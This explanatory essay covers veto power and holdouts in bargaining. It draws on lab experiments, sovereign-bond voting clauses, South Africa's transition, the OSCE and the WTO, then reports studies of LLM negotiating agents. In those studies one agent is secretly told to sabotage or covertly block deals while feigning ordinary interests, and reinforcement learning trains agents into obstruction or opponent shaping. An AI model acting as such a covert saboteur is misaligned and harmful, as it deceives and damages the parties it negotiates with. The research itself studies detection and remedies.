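*Legislative Bargaining Experiments* reports that veto players got larger shares than other proposers, though less than the theory predicts. Groups with a veto player also took longer to agree, mostly when the penalty for delay was small. This was largely because proposers without a veto often failed to get their first offer passed. The experimenters also separated the veto from the right to propose and found that the veto mattered more. This somewhat weakens the case for the suggestion in *Dissertation abstract: Essays on veto bargaining games* (2007)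 to curb veto players by limiting their right to propose, for example by keeping them from chairing the committee.

Under unanimity, everyone has a veto. Miller and Vanberg (2013), in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, put 48 Oxford students into groups of three to divide £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. Half the students played under majority rule and half under unanimity, and each played 15 times with changing partners. In the first round, 87% of proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity.

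Part of that gap arises because unanimity requires both of the other players to accept. Proposers under majority rule soon learned to offer one of them nothing, so the result usually depended on a single partner. If one partner accepts 87% of the time, two equally willing partners will both accept about 76% of the time. By this rough estimate, the need for a second consent explains about 11 of the 17 percentage points, and differences in the offers or in people's willingness to accept them explain the other 6.

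Miller and Vanberg found direct evidence that people were tougher under unanimity. In theory, a player should accept 30% of the money. Players rejected offers at about that level 64% of the time under unanimity and 48% of the time under majority rule. For better offers, the rule made no detectable difference. Their explanation is that a player who refuses under majority rule may get nothing in the next round, while under unanimity the next proposer has to include everyone.

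However, players gained little by refusing. In the few cases that could be followed into a second round, players who had turned down an average of 28% were then offered 32% of a smaller pie, which raised the offer only from £5.60 to £5.76. The difference in passage rates is also only just statistically significant, and the main test treats the votes as independent even though the same students voted repeatedly.

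Unanimity still brought more delay when Tremewan and Vanberg relaxed the rules about who could make an offer and when. The effect of group size is less clear. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, report that proposals fail more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule, whereas *Legislative Bargaining Experiments* describes their follow-up study as finding this only under majority rule. Neither account suggests that proposals in larger groups fail under unanimity as often as the failure arithmetic implies.

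The players in these experiments could not talk to each other, and conversation can remove most of the delay. In *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity* (2018), Agranov and Tergiman had 155 UCLA students divide 250 tokens in groups of five. All five had to agree, and each failed vote cut the total by 20%. In half the sessions, players could message the whole group or particular members before the proposer made an offer.

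| Last five of 15 games | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| First proposal failed | 44% | 7% |
| Share of the money that players kept | 85% | 99% |
| First proposals that split the money equally | 7.5% | 88% |

Without messages, proposers asked for an average of 68 tokens, less than the 90 that the theory predicts but well above an equal share of 50. The other players often refused. Delay was rare in the first game and became common as players gained experience, so confusion about the rules doesn't explain it.

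When groups under unanimity could exchange messages, most discussed fairness in public and settled on 50 each. *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, by the same two researchers, found that under majority rule talk instead raised the proposer's share, because players privately competed to be included by offering to accept less. So a group that must keep unanimity should talk in the open, while in a group that uses majority rule, private talks will tend to favour whoever writes the proposal.

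The result may not carry over to a group whose members have different alternatives to a deal. All five students were in the same position and got nothing without a deal, so an equal split was an obvious answer. In *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* (Merkel and Vanberg, 2020), players received a fixed payment if the talks broke down, and every second of talking made a breakdown more likely. Unanimity led to longer talks and more breakdowns, particularly when these payments were unequal. None of these experiments included anyone who preferred no deal, so they show how voting rules affect holdouts and hard bargainers. A determined blocker would have done more damage under unanimity, however much the others talked about fairness.

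### What the outvoted can lose

A veto also protects people, an idea central to James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the book, a person chooses a voting rule before knowing which side of future votes they will be on. Miller and Vanberg explain that the person must weigh two kinds of loss. "External costs" are the harm that others can impose by outvoting them, which falls to zero under unanimity. "Decision costs" are the time and value that a group wastes on bargaining, which Buchanan and Tullock expected to rise as more people must consent.

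Suppose each of the five parties has 10 without a deal, and three of them propose a project that would reduce the total from 50 to 40. The three would split the 40, getting about 13 each, and the other two would get nothing. The project would pass under majority rule despite the overall loss. A party equally likely to end up in any of the five positions would expect to get 8, which is 2 less than it has now.

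A good project, by contrast, creates 100, or an average of 20 for each of the five parties. If each party has a 5% chance of blocking, the average falls to 17.7 under unanimity, because each party gets only 10 when the project fails. Under majority rule the project almost never fails, so each party gets about 2.3 more on average than under unanimity. Majority rule is therefore better on average if fewer than about half of proposals are harmful.

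That reasoning holds only for parties that win some votes and lose others. An ethnic minority that expects to lose every vote cannot count on later wins to offset its losses, so it has good reason to insist on a veto. Buchanan and Tullock did not recommend majority rule for every decision. Under their argument, a constitution can limit what a majority does and require more people to consent to decisions that could do more harm.

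Majority rule can also lead parties to agree too early. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) finds this both in theory and in the laboratory. Say the five parties can divide 100 today or 150 next year, and each expects to get 30 if they wait. A proposer can buy two votes today for 60 and keep 40. The deal passes, and the group gives up the extra 50 it would have had next year. Under unanimity, the proposer would have to give the other four 120, which is more than the 100 available today, so they wait.

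One compromise is to let a majority decide unless a member explicitly vetoes the proposal, so a party can vote no without stopping the others. Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe found in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016) that this works better than plain unanimity when voters need to pool what they know. It should help with members who have mild doubts, but a blocker would use its veto.

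If the parties already decide by unanimity, a blocker can veto a new voting rule as easily as it can veto an agreement. The parties have a better chance of adopting one before the talks begin, when nobody yet knows who will be outvoted.

### What happens after the vote

A voting rule may not remove a block if the outvoted party can still wreck the agreement. In the earlier example, a party with no vote could demand up to 40 of the 100 because it could wreck the others' deal half the time. A party that loses a vote but keeps that power could do the same. A voting rule works best when the agreement takes effect without the outvoted party's cooperation.

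Voting rules in sovereign bonds come close to stopping one party from blocking. Bonds issued under New York law traditionally needed every holder's consent to change the payment terms, which gave each creditor the kind of leverage that Argentina's holdouts used. *Collective action clauses*, which usually let the holders of 75% of a bond bind the rest, became common in these bonds from 2003, when Mexico issued a prominent early example. A creditor who loses the vote cannot hold out for the old terms, because a court will enforce only the new ones.

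The early clauses applied to one bond at a time, so a fund could still block a restructuring of a bond by buying just over a quarter of it. At 30 cents on the dollar, that share of a $1 billion bond would cost about $75 million. In 2012, Greece's parliament passed a law that let a large majority bind all holders of bonds under Greek law, but it could not do the same for bonds under foreign law, where creditors voted bond by bond. Holders of about €6.4 billion stayed out of the restructuring, and Greece kept paying them in full.

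In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a clause that lets creditors vote across many bonds together. If bonds worth $65 billion voted as one, a blocking share at the same price would cost nearly $5 billion. Pooled voting also gives the debtor some power over whose votes count. During its 2020 restructuring, Argentina wanted to be able to leave bonds out of the pool after seeing the votes, and creditors won limits on this in the new contracts. The clauses have removed most of the power to block a restructuring of bonds that contain them, but that power remains for loans and older bonds without them.

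**South Africa's** negotiators used a looser rule during the transition from apartheid. Under *sufficient consensus*, the talks could move on when enough parties agreed, even if others objected. Twenty-six parties took part in the 1993 talks, but in practice only the African National Congress (ANC) and the National Party government kept a veto.

The Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party led by Mangosuthu Buthelezi, walked out of the talks in July 1993 after the others set an election date over its objections. It challenged the decision in court and lost, then threatened to boycott the election while political violence killed hundreds of people in its home region. It agreed to take part only a week before the vote in April 1994, after the other leaders promised to recognize the Zulu monarchy and accept international mediation on its remaining demands. The ballots had already been printed,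 so officials had to add the party with stickers.

Sufficient consensus let the main parties finish the constitution and keep to the election date, which unanimity would probably have prevented. But Inkatha shifted its obstruction from the negotiations to the election, and the other parties still had to make concessions to win its cooperation. They may have conceded less than they would have in 1993, because Inkatha now risked being left out of the new parliament. The promised mediation never took place.

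The two main parties had also fought over voting rules for the next stage, and talks broke down in 1992 partly because the National Party wanted a higher threshold for approving the final constitution than the ANC would accept. They eventually settled on a two-thirds vote in an elected assembly, which would be bound by principles they had agreed on beforehand. The ANC won about 63% of the vote in 1994, so it couldn't write the constitution alone.

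The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) normally needs the consent of all 57 members to act. In 1992 its predecessor, the CSCE, adopted an exception called *consensus minus one*. It lets the other members act without the consent of a state responsible for "clear, gross and uncorrected violations" of its commitments, but only through political steps outside that state's territory.

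They used it that year to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. Yugoslavia could not veto its own suspension, but it could still block work that needed its permission. In 1993 it refused to extend the CSCE's monitoring missions in Kosovo, Sandžak and Vojvodina as long as it was suspended, and the monitors had to leave.

The exception also fails if the accused state has one reliable ally. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Belarus could have vetoed any attempt to suspend Russia. Russia blocked an extension of the OSCE's monitoring mission in Ukraine that March, and later prevented Estonia from chairing the organization in 2024. Other members got around some of Russia's obstruction by paying for a separate support programme in Ukraine through voluntary contributions. Such a programme needs donors and Ukraine's permission, but not Russia's vote.

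**The World Trade Organization (WTO)** has more than 160 members and usually decides by consensus, which means that no member present formally objects. When consensus fails, willing members sometimes make an agreement among themselves. In one successful example, the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, participants abolished tariffs on products such as computers, but only once they accounted for about 90% of world trade in them. They gave the lower tariffs to every WTO member, so countries that stayed out benefited without cutting their own. The participants could accept this free riding because they already accounted for most of the trade.

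An agreement among the willing removes the block only if they can manage without the party that refuses. A tariff cut can survive a few small free riders, but a fishing limit may be worthless if a large fleet ignores it. Some of these agreements also need consensus before they can become part of the WTO's rules, so a member that can't block the terms can still block their legal status. More than 120 members supported an agreement to make foreign investment easier, but India and South Africa prevented its incorporation at the ministerial conference of February 2024.

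WTO members have also used such an agreement to replace a blocked institution. The United States refused to approve new judges for the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few to hear cases. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members set up their own system of appeals by arbitration. It binds only those that join. In a dispute with a country outside the arrangement, such as the United States, the losing side can still appeal to the original appeals body, which leaves the case undecided because that body has no judges to hear it.

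## What happens when one AI agent tries to prevent agreement?

If four votes out of five can pass an agreement, one party shouldn't be able to block it. Real negotiations are poor tests of this, because outsiders rarely know what each party would have accepted or whether a refusal was sabotage. Researchers can avoid both problems by running negotiations among AI agents, which in these experiments are large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They set every agent's payoffs, secretly instruct one agent to block agreement, and repeat the talks hundreds of times. The blocker obstructs because of those instructions, not because it learned to do so in training.

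### Six parties and 720 possible deals

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a *scorable game*, an exercise from negotiation courses in which each outcome is worth a set number of points to each party. In one version, a company wants to build a sports complex on the Scottish coast. It negotiates with the ministry that would fund it, an environmental group, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and the local governor. The five issues include the site, the size of the grant and the share of jobs for union members.

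Each issue has three to five options, which gives 720 possible deals. Every party has secret scores for the options, worth at most 100 in total, and a minimum score it needs. A deal succeeds if at least five of the six parties get their minimum, including the company and the ministry, which both have a veto. Only 55 deals meet this condition, and 12 satisfy all six parties. The agents speak one at a time for 24 rounds, and the company, as the lead party, then makes a final proposal that decides the game.

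When all six agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and aimed to compromise, 81% of games succeeded. The researchers then made one agent a saboteur and set its no-deal payoff above 100, so that no deal could satisfy it. The saboteur tried to prevent agreement by isolating one of the other parties. The success rate fell to 63% when the saboteur chose its target and to 58% when the researchers chose the target.

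A greedy lead party did far more damage. It still wanted a deal but tried to get as many points as it could, and success fell to 27%. A hard bargainer in that position can do more harm than a saboteur in another role because the lead party has a veto and writes the final proposal.

When saboteurs chose their own victims, their proposals often differed so much from everyone else's that the other agents noticed and stayed with the majority. A victim assigned to the saboteur was at greater risk, especially when the saboteur's preferences matched those of the company and the ministry. The three could then side against the victim, which got a lower score in the final deal. So a saboteur that fails to prevent a deal may still influence who loses from it.

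Compromising agents sometimes gave a greedy one too much. In one game, they all settled on terms that gave the greedy party its highest score. In another, the lead party conceded so much that, without a bonus for unanimous support, its final proposal was worth only 49 points to it, below its minimum of 55.

Some of the fall in success may not have been caused by the saboteur's behaviour. Normally, a deal can succeed even if one of the four parties without a veto is unhappy with it. A saboteur is always unhappy, so the deal has to satisfy all of the other five. When Abdelnabi and colleagues changed the minimums so that only 30 deals could succeed instead of 55, success fell to 65% without any saboteur. The need to satisfy all of the other five could therefore explain much of the drop to 63%, depending on how many deals suited them.

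The difference between 81% and 63% could also be due to chance, since there were only 20 games per version. By a rough calculation, its margin of error is about 27 points. The drop to 27% is too large for chance to explain.

Incompetence did as much harm as sabotage. When the weaker GPT-3.5 played the lead party and GPT-4 played the other five, success fell to 50%, partly because the lead often proposed deals below its own minimum. Someone who saw only the results could easily have suspected sabotage.

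### What the replications found

Two teams at the University of Amsterdam later repeated the experiments with other models. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) points out that the agents don't really vote, because the program counts a party as accepting any final proposal that meets its minimum. Only the lead party makes a decision, so the others can affect the result only by persuading it.

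One experiment tested how much this persuasion matters by having the lead party choose a deal alone, using the public description of the game. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, the lead party succeeded in 8 games out of 10, the same as after a full negotiation. When the prompt structured the agent's reasoning differently, it succeeded in only 3 games out of 10 alone, compared with 7 after negotiation. So talking may matter less than the original study assumed, but it can still help.

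The other team, Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, ran 20 games per version. The table shows how often the final deal succeeded in the original study and both replications.

| Version of the game | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini (2025) | Qwen2.5-32B (2025) | GPT-4o mini (2026) | Qwen2.5-72B (2026) |
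|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compromise | 81% | 70% | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| Saboteur picks its victim | 63% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur has an assigned victim | 58% | 70% | 90% | 70% | 85% |
| Lead party is greedy | 27% | – | – | 45% | 50% |

The replications reproduced the damage from a greedy lead party, although it was small for GPT-4o mini, but mostly did not reproduce the damage from a saboteur. When the saboteur picked its own victim, the success rate never fell in the replications, and with GPT-4o mini it rose in both. When the saboteur had an assigned victim, the only drop was from 100% to 90%, or one game in ten.

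It seems unlikely that a saboteur really helped the others agree. The 55% success rate without one may have been unusually low, since the other team got 70% to 80% with the same model. García and colleagues suggest that the lead party takes little notice of the other agents. If so, a saboteur would have little effect.

Carrasco Pollo and colleagues regard the original claim about greedy and hostile agents as confirmed. As expected, greedy agents' own scores rose, and the scores of saboteurs' assigned victims fell. But the claim was also that such behaviour harms the group, and the success rates they report for saboteurs don't support that.

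They also found errors in the original program. If the lead party's final proposal was invalid, the program used an earlier one. The program also always let the lead party fall 10 points short of its minimum. Both errors could inflate success rates. The game is also easier for newer models. Two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, succeeded in 90% and 95% of games without a saboteur.

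### A covert blocker in a game with real votes

Sarker and colleagues changed the rules so that every agent decides how to vote. Five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each, which gives 1,024 possible deals. They take turns proposing a complete deal, and the other four vote without seeing one another's votes. The proposer's vote counts as a yes, and a deal needs four votes out of five, so two refusals block it. The first deal to pass ends the game. If no deal passes within 15 rounds, each party gets its no-deal payoff.

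The same five parties play 20 games in a row, with different terms to settle in each game. One party is a covert blocker, which pretends to have ordinary interests but whose no-deal payoff is again above 100.

The other four parties are honest. In one set of games, two of them are hard bargainers, who refuse offers barely above their no-deal payoff until they are convinced the others won't give more. The other two are pragmatists, who accept any reasonably good deal. A second set of games has one hard bargainer and three pragmatists. Every game contains between 7 and 10 deals that give all four honest parties at least their no-deal payoff, so the honest parties can always pass a deal without the blocker's vote.

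With two hard bargainers, agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reached agreement in 47% of 200 games, and agents running on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 41.5% of another 200.

### Three ways to keep a trust score

To test whether the agents would do better if they learned from earlier games, the researchers gave them a private trust score for each counterpart. The scores run from 0 to 1, start at 0.5, and are the only thing the agents remember from one game to the next. After each game, every honest agent reads the full public record and updates its scores by one of three methods.

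Under Jøsang and Ismail's *beta reputation system*, the agent only counts instances of good and bad conduct, and ordinary code calculates the score. Each game with any evidence has the same total weight, no matter how many events the agent counts, so one long game with many disputes can't outweigh several calm ones.

Under the *rubric*, the agent calculates five measures for each party:

- how often its refusal was one of the two that defeated a deal
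- how much support its own proposals got
- how often it refused a deal that most of the others accepted
- how often its proposals failed by a single vote
- how often its votes contradicted its stated priorities

The agent chooses how to weight these measures and combines them into a rating for the game. The new trust score is 70% of the old score plus 30% of this rating. A trust score that starts at 0.5 would fall to 0.41 after one game and 0.25 after five if the party's rating was 0.2 in every game.

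Under *free-form* assessment, the agent chooses its own criteria and applies the same 70–30 rule. Gemini and Grok agents reported giving about three-quarters of the weight to whether a party was consistent and willing to compromise, and at most 3.3% to obstruction.

### Identifying the blocker

An agent counts as identifying the blocker if it trusts that party less than each of the other three. Random guessing would identify the blocker 25% of the time. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, Gemini and Grok agents identified the blocker in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the method.

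No method worked best for both models. Over all 20 games, free-form assessment identified the blocker about 98% of the time for Gemini but 75% to 89% of the time for Grok. The rubric identified it 74% to 77% of the time for Gemini and 95% to 97% for Grok. The beta system stayed between 89% and 96% for both, which makes it the safest choice when nobody knows which method suits a model.

In tests that mixed the two models and used free-form assessment, Grok blockers were also harder to identify than Gemini blockers. Honest agents identified a Grok blocker 89% to 96% of the time and a Gemini blocker about 97% to 99% of the time.

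Hard bargainers could be surprisingly trusting of the blocker. Among Grok agents that chose their own criteria and had advice on using their scores, hard bargainers gave it an average trust score of 0.56, compared with 0.31 from pragmatists. In their private notes, hard bargainers often treated constant refusal as a sign of reliability, while pragmatists saw it as unwillingness to cooperate. (The same parties always had the same roles, so the difference could come from the parties' identities instead.)

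Every group in the experiment contained exactly one blocker, so the honest agents only needed to give it the lowest score. In a group without a blocker, some honest party would still have the lowest score. The results therefore show that agents can often pick out a blocker, but not how often they would wrongly suspect an honest party when no blocker is present.

### Knowing whom to distrust is not enough

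Trust scores alone did not reliably increase agreement. In half of the versions with trust scores, the researchers also advised the honest agents on how to use them. They told the agents to give less weight to a distrusted party's claims, and to consider settling with trusted parties instead of waiting for a persistent blocker to change its mind. They also told agents making proposals to give up on a vote they were unlikely to win and try to satisfy everyone else.

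The researchers also ran two controls with this advice. In one, every trust score stayed at 0.5, to test whether the advice worked by itself. In the other, the scores were random, to test whether any differences between scores would help. The table shows how often the agents reached a deal. The margins of error are about 5 to 12 points.

| What the honest agents had | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Grok, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one hard bargainer | Grok, one hard bargainer |
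|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores fixed at 0.5, with advice | 41.5% | 36.5% | 31% | 49% |
| Random scores, with advice | 46.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% | 55.5% |
| Beta scores, no advice | 53% | 45.5% | 45% | 35.5% |
| Beta scores, with advice | 50.5% | 50.5% | 46% | 68.5% |
| Free-form scores, no advice | 47% | 46.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| Free-form scores, with advice | 47% | 53.5% | 52.5% | 68.5% |

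Without advice, no scoring method raised agreement by a statistically significant amount. With advice, Grok's agreement rate rose by 9 to 23 points under all three methods in both sets of games. Gemini usually gained much less, even though its free-form scores were the most accurate. None of its changes was significant in the games with two hard bargainers, and its largest gain in the other set was 16 points.

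The controls suggest that the advice works only with informative scores. With fixed scores, agreement was 5 to 5.5 points lower than with no scores in three of the four comparisons. Random scores made no significant difference, and real scores with advice did better than random ones in 11 of 12 comparisons. The 23-point gain may still overstate the value of knowing who the blocker is, because Grok agents in the same games agreed 10 points more often with random scores than with none. That leaves 13 points for the information in the real scores.

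Sarker and colleagues call the unused value of trust the *trust–agreement gap*. It is the highest agreement rate a model could reach with its trust scores, given the best possible instructions for using them, minus the rate it actually reaches. Nobody can test every possible instruction, but if one raises agreement by 20 points without changing the scores, the gap must be at least 20 points.

To test whether advice helps agents use scores better, researchers gave advised Grok agents the scores that unadvised Grok agents had formed. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose from 35.5% to 66% for beta scores, from 37% to 65% for rubric scores and from 45% to 61.5% for free-form scores. Letting the advised agents form their own scores made no clear further difference, so the gain came almost entirely from using the scores better. With two hard bargainers, the gains were only 3.5 to 8 points and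 could have been due to chance.

Part of the largest of these gains only made up for a loss. Grok agents with beta scores and no advice agreed 35.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for agents with no scores. Measured against the agents with no scores, the gain was about 20 points instead of 30.

Agents that identify the blocker more often don't necessarily reach more deals. In a test of different starting trust scores, Grok agents that started with a score of 0.1 for everyone identified the blocker 14 percentage points more often than agents that started at 0.9. But they reached a deal in 51.5% of games, compared with 53.5% for the more trusting agents.

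Trust scores can also make outcomes worse. When Grok ran without its reasoning mode, the rubric and advice together reduced agreement from 66.5% to 41%. The honest parties' average gain over their no-deal payoffs also fell, from 7.2 points to 3.8, so the agents weren't just avoiding bad deals.

### Why four willing parties could not agree

A deal could survive only one refusal, so once the blocker refused, all four honest parties had to agree, which gave each of them a veto. For Gemini agents with trust scores, most failed games included at least one near miss. In about 90% of their failures with two hard bargainers, an honest party had proposed a deal that suited all four, but one hard bargainer and the blocker had rejected it. For Grok agents with trust scores, the figure was up to 48%.

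By a rough calculation, a single blocking vote can cut a deal's chance of passing from about 48% to about 8%. Without trust scores, Gemini's hard bargainers rejected 72% of the proposals that met their minimum. Suppose a pragmatist proposes a deal that suits all four honest parties, the other pragmatist accepts, and the two hard bargainers decide independently. If the fifth party accepts, only one hard bargainer needs to accept (1 − 0.72² ≈ 48%). If the fifth party is a blocker and refuses, both must accept (0.28² ≈ 8%). In the actual games, 9% of the honest parties' proposals that suited all four passed.

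Hard bargainers often held out for something they couldn't get. In one game, an agent rejected a deal worth 77 points because it hoped for 92. But the best deal that all four honest parties could accept was worth only about 83 to a hard bargainer on average. If the agent would get 65 points without a deal and could realistically hope for 83, it would need more than a two-in-three chance of getting the better deal to justify rejecting 77. Fewer than half of these games ended in any deal.

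The agent that cast the deciding refusal had usually identified the blocker already. But its private notes rarely showed (in only 0.8% of cases) that it understood its vote was decisive. Some agents wrongly assumed that the deal was already lost. In one game, an agent refused because it expected two other parties to refuse as well. One of them accepted, and the deal failed by a single vote.

Advice helped Grok agents avoid these mistakes. With the same trust scores, their hard bargainers rejected acceptable proposals less often after getting the advice, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Proposers also planned more often to pass proposals without the blocker's vote. They did so in at most 13% of the analysed proposals without trust scores, 19% to 37% with scores, and 41% to 52% with both scores and advice.

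Gemini agents ignored or overrode their trust scores in 74% to 94% of their deciding refusals, compared with 10% to 16% for Grok. This could explain why Gemini agents gained less from the advice. But this evidence comes from the agents' written reasoning, which may not show what caused their votes.

Distrust also led agents to turn down offers that would have benefited them. Among offers that met their minimum, they accepted 46% to 58% from trusted proposers and only 19% to 42% from distrusted ones. A deal in this game takes effect as soon as it passes, so the risk of broken promises doesn't justify this caution. The blocker's vote also counts as a yes on any deal it proposes, so the deal can pass even if one honest party refuses. Still, a blocker has good reason to propose only deals it expects to fail, and it may offer one party attractive terms to encourage that party to keep holding out.

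### How much does the blocker matter?

Some models reached agreement almost every time despite the blocker. With two hard bargainers and no trust scores, agents running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash agreed in 94.5% of games, after an average of seven rounds. Gemini and Grok agents took more than twelve rounds when they agreed at all. DeepSeek's agreement rate was already so high that trust scores could raise it only slightly, and with them it stayed between 92.5% and 97%.

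Even DeepSeek's hard bargainers rejected 58% of the proposals that met their minimum, compared with 72% for Gemini's and 81% for Grok's. But small differences add up over many rounds. Honest proposals that suited all four honest parties passed 31% of the time with DeepSeek and 9% of the time with Gemini. If each game included six such proposals with independent outcomes, at least one would pass in 89% of games at DeepSeek's rate and 43% at Gemini's, close to the actual agreement rates.

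A high agreement rate can also come from agents that accept almost anything. When OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini ran without its reasoning mode, it agreed in 99.5% of games, but in about two-thirds of those agreements at least one honest party accepted less than its no-deal payoff. The honest parties gained an average of 4.8 points over their no-deal payoffs, compared with 17.5 for DeepSeek's agents and 8.6 for Gemini's, even though Gemini's agents failed to agree in over half of their games. DeepSeek's agents almost never accepted a deal below their minimum, so their high agreement rate is much better evidence that a group can cope with a blocker.

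Sarker and colleagues put a blocker in every game, including the controls, so their study can't show how much agreement it prevented. Gemini's hard bargainers refused so many acceptable offers that some games might have failed even without the blocker. The calculation above suggests the blocker's vote mattered a lot, but it assumes the hard bargainers would behave the same way without a blocker. It also replaces the blocker with a party that always accepts, whereas a real fifth party would have its own minimum and might reject some deals that suited the other four.

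## Do the remedies work on AI agents that learn?

The blockers in those experiments obstructed because a prompt told them to, so deleting that instruction should stop them. A *learned blocker* has no such instruction to delete. It obstructs because its training rewarded obstructive behaviour, which its developer may never have wanted.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a numerical reward for the result. Training then makes the better-rewarded actions more likely. Suppose the fifth party is such an agent, with the payoffs from the side-payment example. It gets 20 for signing at once. If it blocks, it gets 30 when the others pay and 15 when they don't. If they pay 80% of the time, well above the one-in-three threshold, blocking earns an average of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27.

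A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), runs the same negotiation several times and compares each run's reward with the group's average. Suppose the agent signs at once in four of eight runs and blocks in the other four, and the other parties pay it in three of the runs where it blocks. The average reward is about 23. Signing earns less than that and paid blocking earns more, so the update makes the agent less likely to sign and more likely to block. After many updates, it blocks almost every time. If the other parties paid only 20% of the time, blocking would earn an average of 18, and the agent would gradually return to signing.

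An agent can learn to obstruct without aiming to, so Stedman's method of choosing a strategy based on a spoiler's goals may give little guidance. It is more useful to know what the training rewarded and how often the training partners gave in, and a developer can look up both.

### Does training make negotiators obstruct?

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mid-sized language model to buy products from a copy of itself. Its reward was the share of the surplus it captured, with 0 for failed talks and −1 for offering more than its budget. It soon learned to open with very low offers. Between the 12th and 20th of 60 training iterations, the seller kept walking away and the deal rate fell to its lowest point, so the buyer was in effect a blocker.

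The average reward levelled off during this phase rather than falling, because a few very cheap purchases made up for the many failed deals. A developer who tracked only the reward could have stopped training there and unknowingly released an agent that caused most of its own deals to fail.

Further training corrected the deadlock by teaching the buyer to concede when necessary. On products it had not trained on, the buyer reached a deal in 92% of talks, up from 73% before training, and captured 84% of the surplus in those deals, up from 24%.

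The result was less reassuring against an unfamiliar and stronger seller, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The trained buyer closed 75% of its deals, while GPT-5.4 in the buyer's role closed 91%. Yet the trained buyer's average reward was 0.41, against 0.18 for GPT-5.4, so a company that cared only about its own reward would choose the trained buyer even though its talks failed nearly three times as often. (The paper also gives 0.41 as the trained buyer's share of completed deals, but both can't be right when a quarter of the talks fail. If the figures are shares, the average rewards are about 0.31 and 0.17, and the trained buyer still ranks first.) Training didn't cause the extra failures, because the untrained model closed only 60.5% of its deals with this seller.

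How much an agent risks a breakdown should depend on the reward it gets when talks fail. Suppose it can have 0.5 for certain or hold out for 0.7:

| Reward when the talks fail | Chance of success needed to justify holding out |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| −0.3 | 80% |
| −1 | 88% |

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, used the middle value. They trained sellers of four sizes to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms, then tested them on buyers they had not met in training. Each size was trained at two learning rates. At the higher rate, the two largest sellers usually opened with an ambitious package. The largest asked for terms worth 0.757 to it on a scale from 0 to 1 and settled for 0.622. Its average score, which counts every failure as −0.3, was almost the same at 0.623, so it can hardly ever have failed to agree. This seller learned to bargain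 hard without blocking, though one training run per setting can't show how reliably that happens.

Training can also push an agent too far towards agreement. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) trained two models to imitate recorded negotiations. The models' share of the surplus roughly doubled, but they closed fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then restored the deal rate but reversed most of the gain in surplus share. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to a reward that was zero both for sensibly walking away and for accepting a losing deal. In talks where no price suited both sides, the smaller model, as a seller facing an unfamiliar buyer, struck a deal in 0.25% of cases after imitation and 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

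None of these agents had to win the consent of a whole group, and no one trained an agent that preferred no deal to an agreement. The studies show that training can produce hard bargainers and, for a time, blockers. We can only infer that it could also produce a blocker in a five-party negotiation.

### Two ideas of a fair deal

Two agents can also block each other when neither is greedy. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies agents whose owners train them separately and may have different ideas of fairness. In the paper's simplest game, two players simultaneously choose between two plans. If both choose the first plan, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

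An agent trained to maximize the total prefers a plan that gives the two agents 4 and 1 over a plan that gives them 2 each, because the total is 5 rather than 4. An agent trained to help whoever is worse off prefers the second plan, because the worse-off agent gets 2 rather than 1. Both choices are defensible, but if the agents choose different plans, they get nothing. In the experiments, agents trained separately on the same criterion did slightly worse than agents trained together, while agents trained on different criteria did much worse. The same methods usually led to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate.

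Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept more than one criterion. When an agent notices that its counterpart is following a different criterion, it picks again at random from those it accepts. If both agents accept the same two criteria, they have an even chance of matching on each draw, so they need two draws on average. In the tests, coordination failed only when the two agents had no criterion in common.

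A flexible agent that accepts either fairness criterion will end up following its counterpart's criterion if the counterpart accepts only one. The stubborn agent then gets its preferred outcome every time, so a developer who wants the best result for a client has a reason to train a stubborn agent, and two such developers may end up with no deal. The parties can avoid this by agreeing on a criterion before they train their agents, but then they have to negotiate over the criterion.

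### Paying an agent that learns

The payoff example treats the 80% payment rate as fixed, but a blocker can change that rate if the other parties also learn. Suppose it makes the talks fail whenever they don't pay. It then gets its no-deal payoff of 10, minus 5 for blocking, which is 15 less than it would get by signing. The other four get 40 when they refuse to pay and 65 when they pay, so they learn to pay. If they take ten failed negotiations to learn this, the blocker gives up 150. It then earns 30 instead of 20 each time, and comes out ahead after another fifteen negotiations.

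In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to influence its opponent's learning in this way. In the version of the prisoner's dilemma they used, each player loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3. Their agent played against a *naive learner*, which improves its play as if the opponent's behaviour were fixed.

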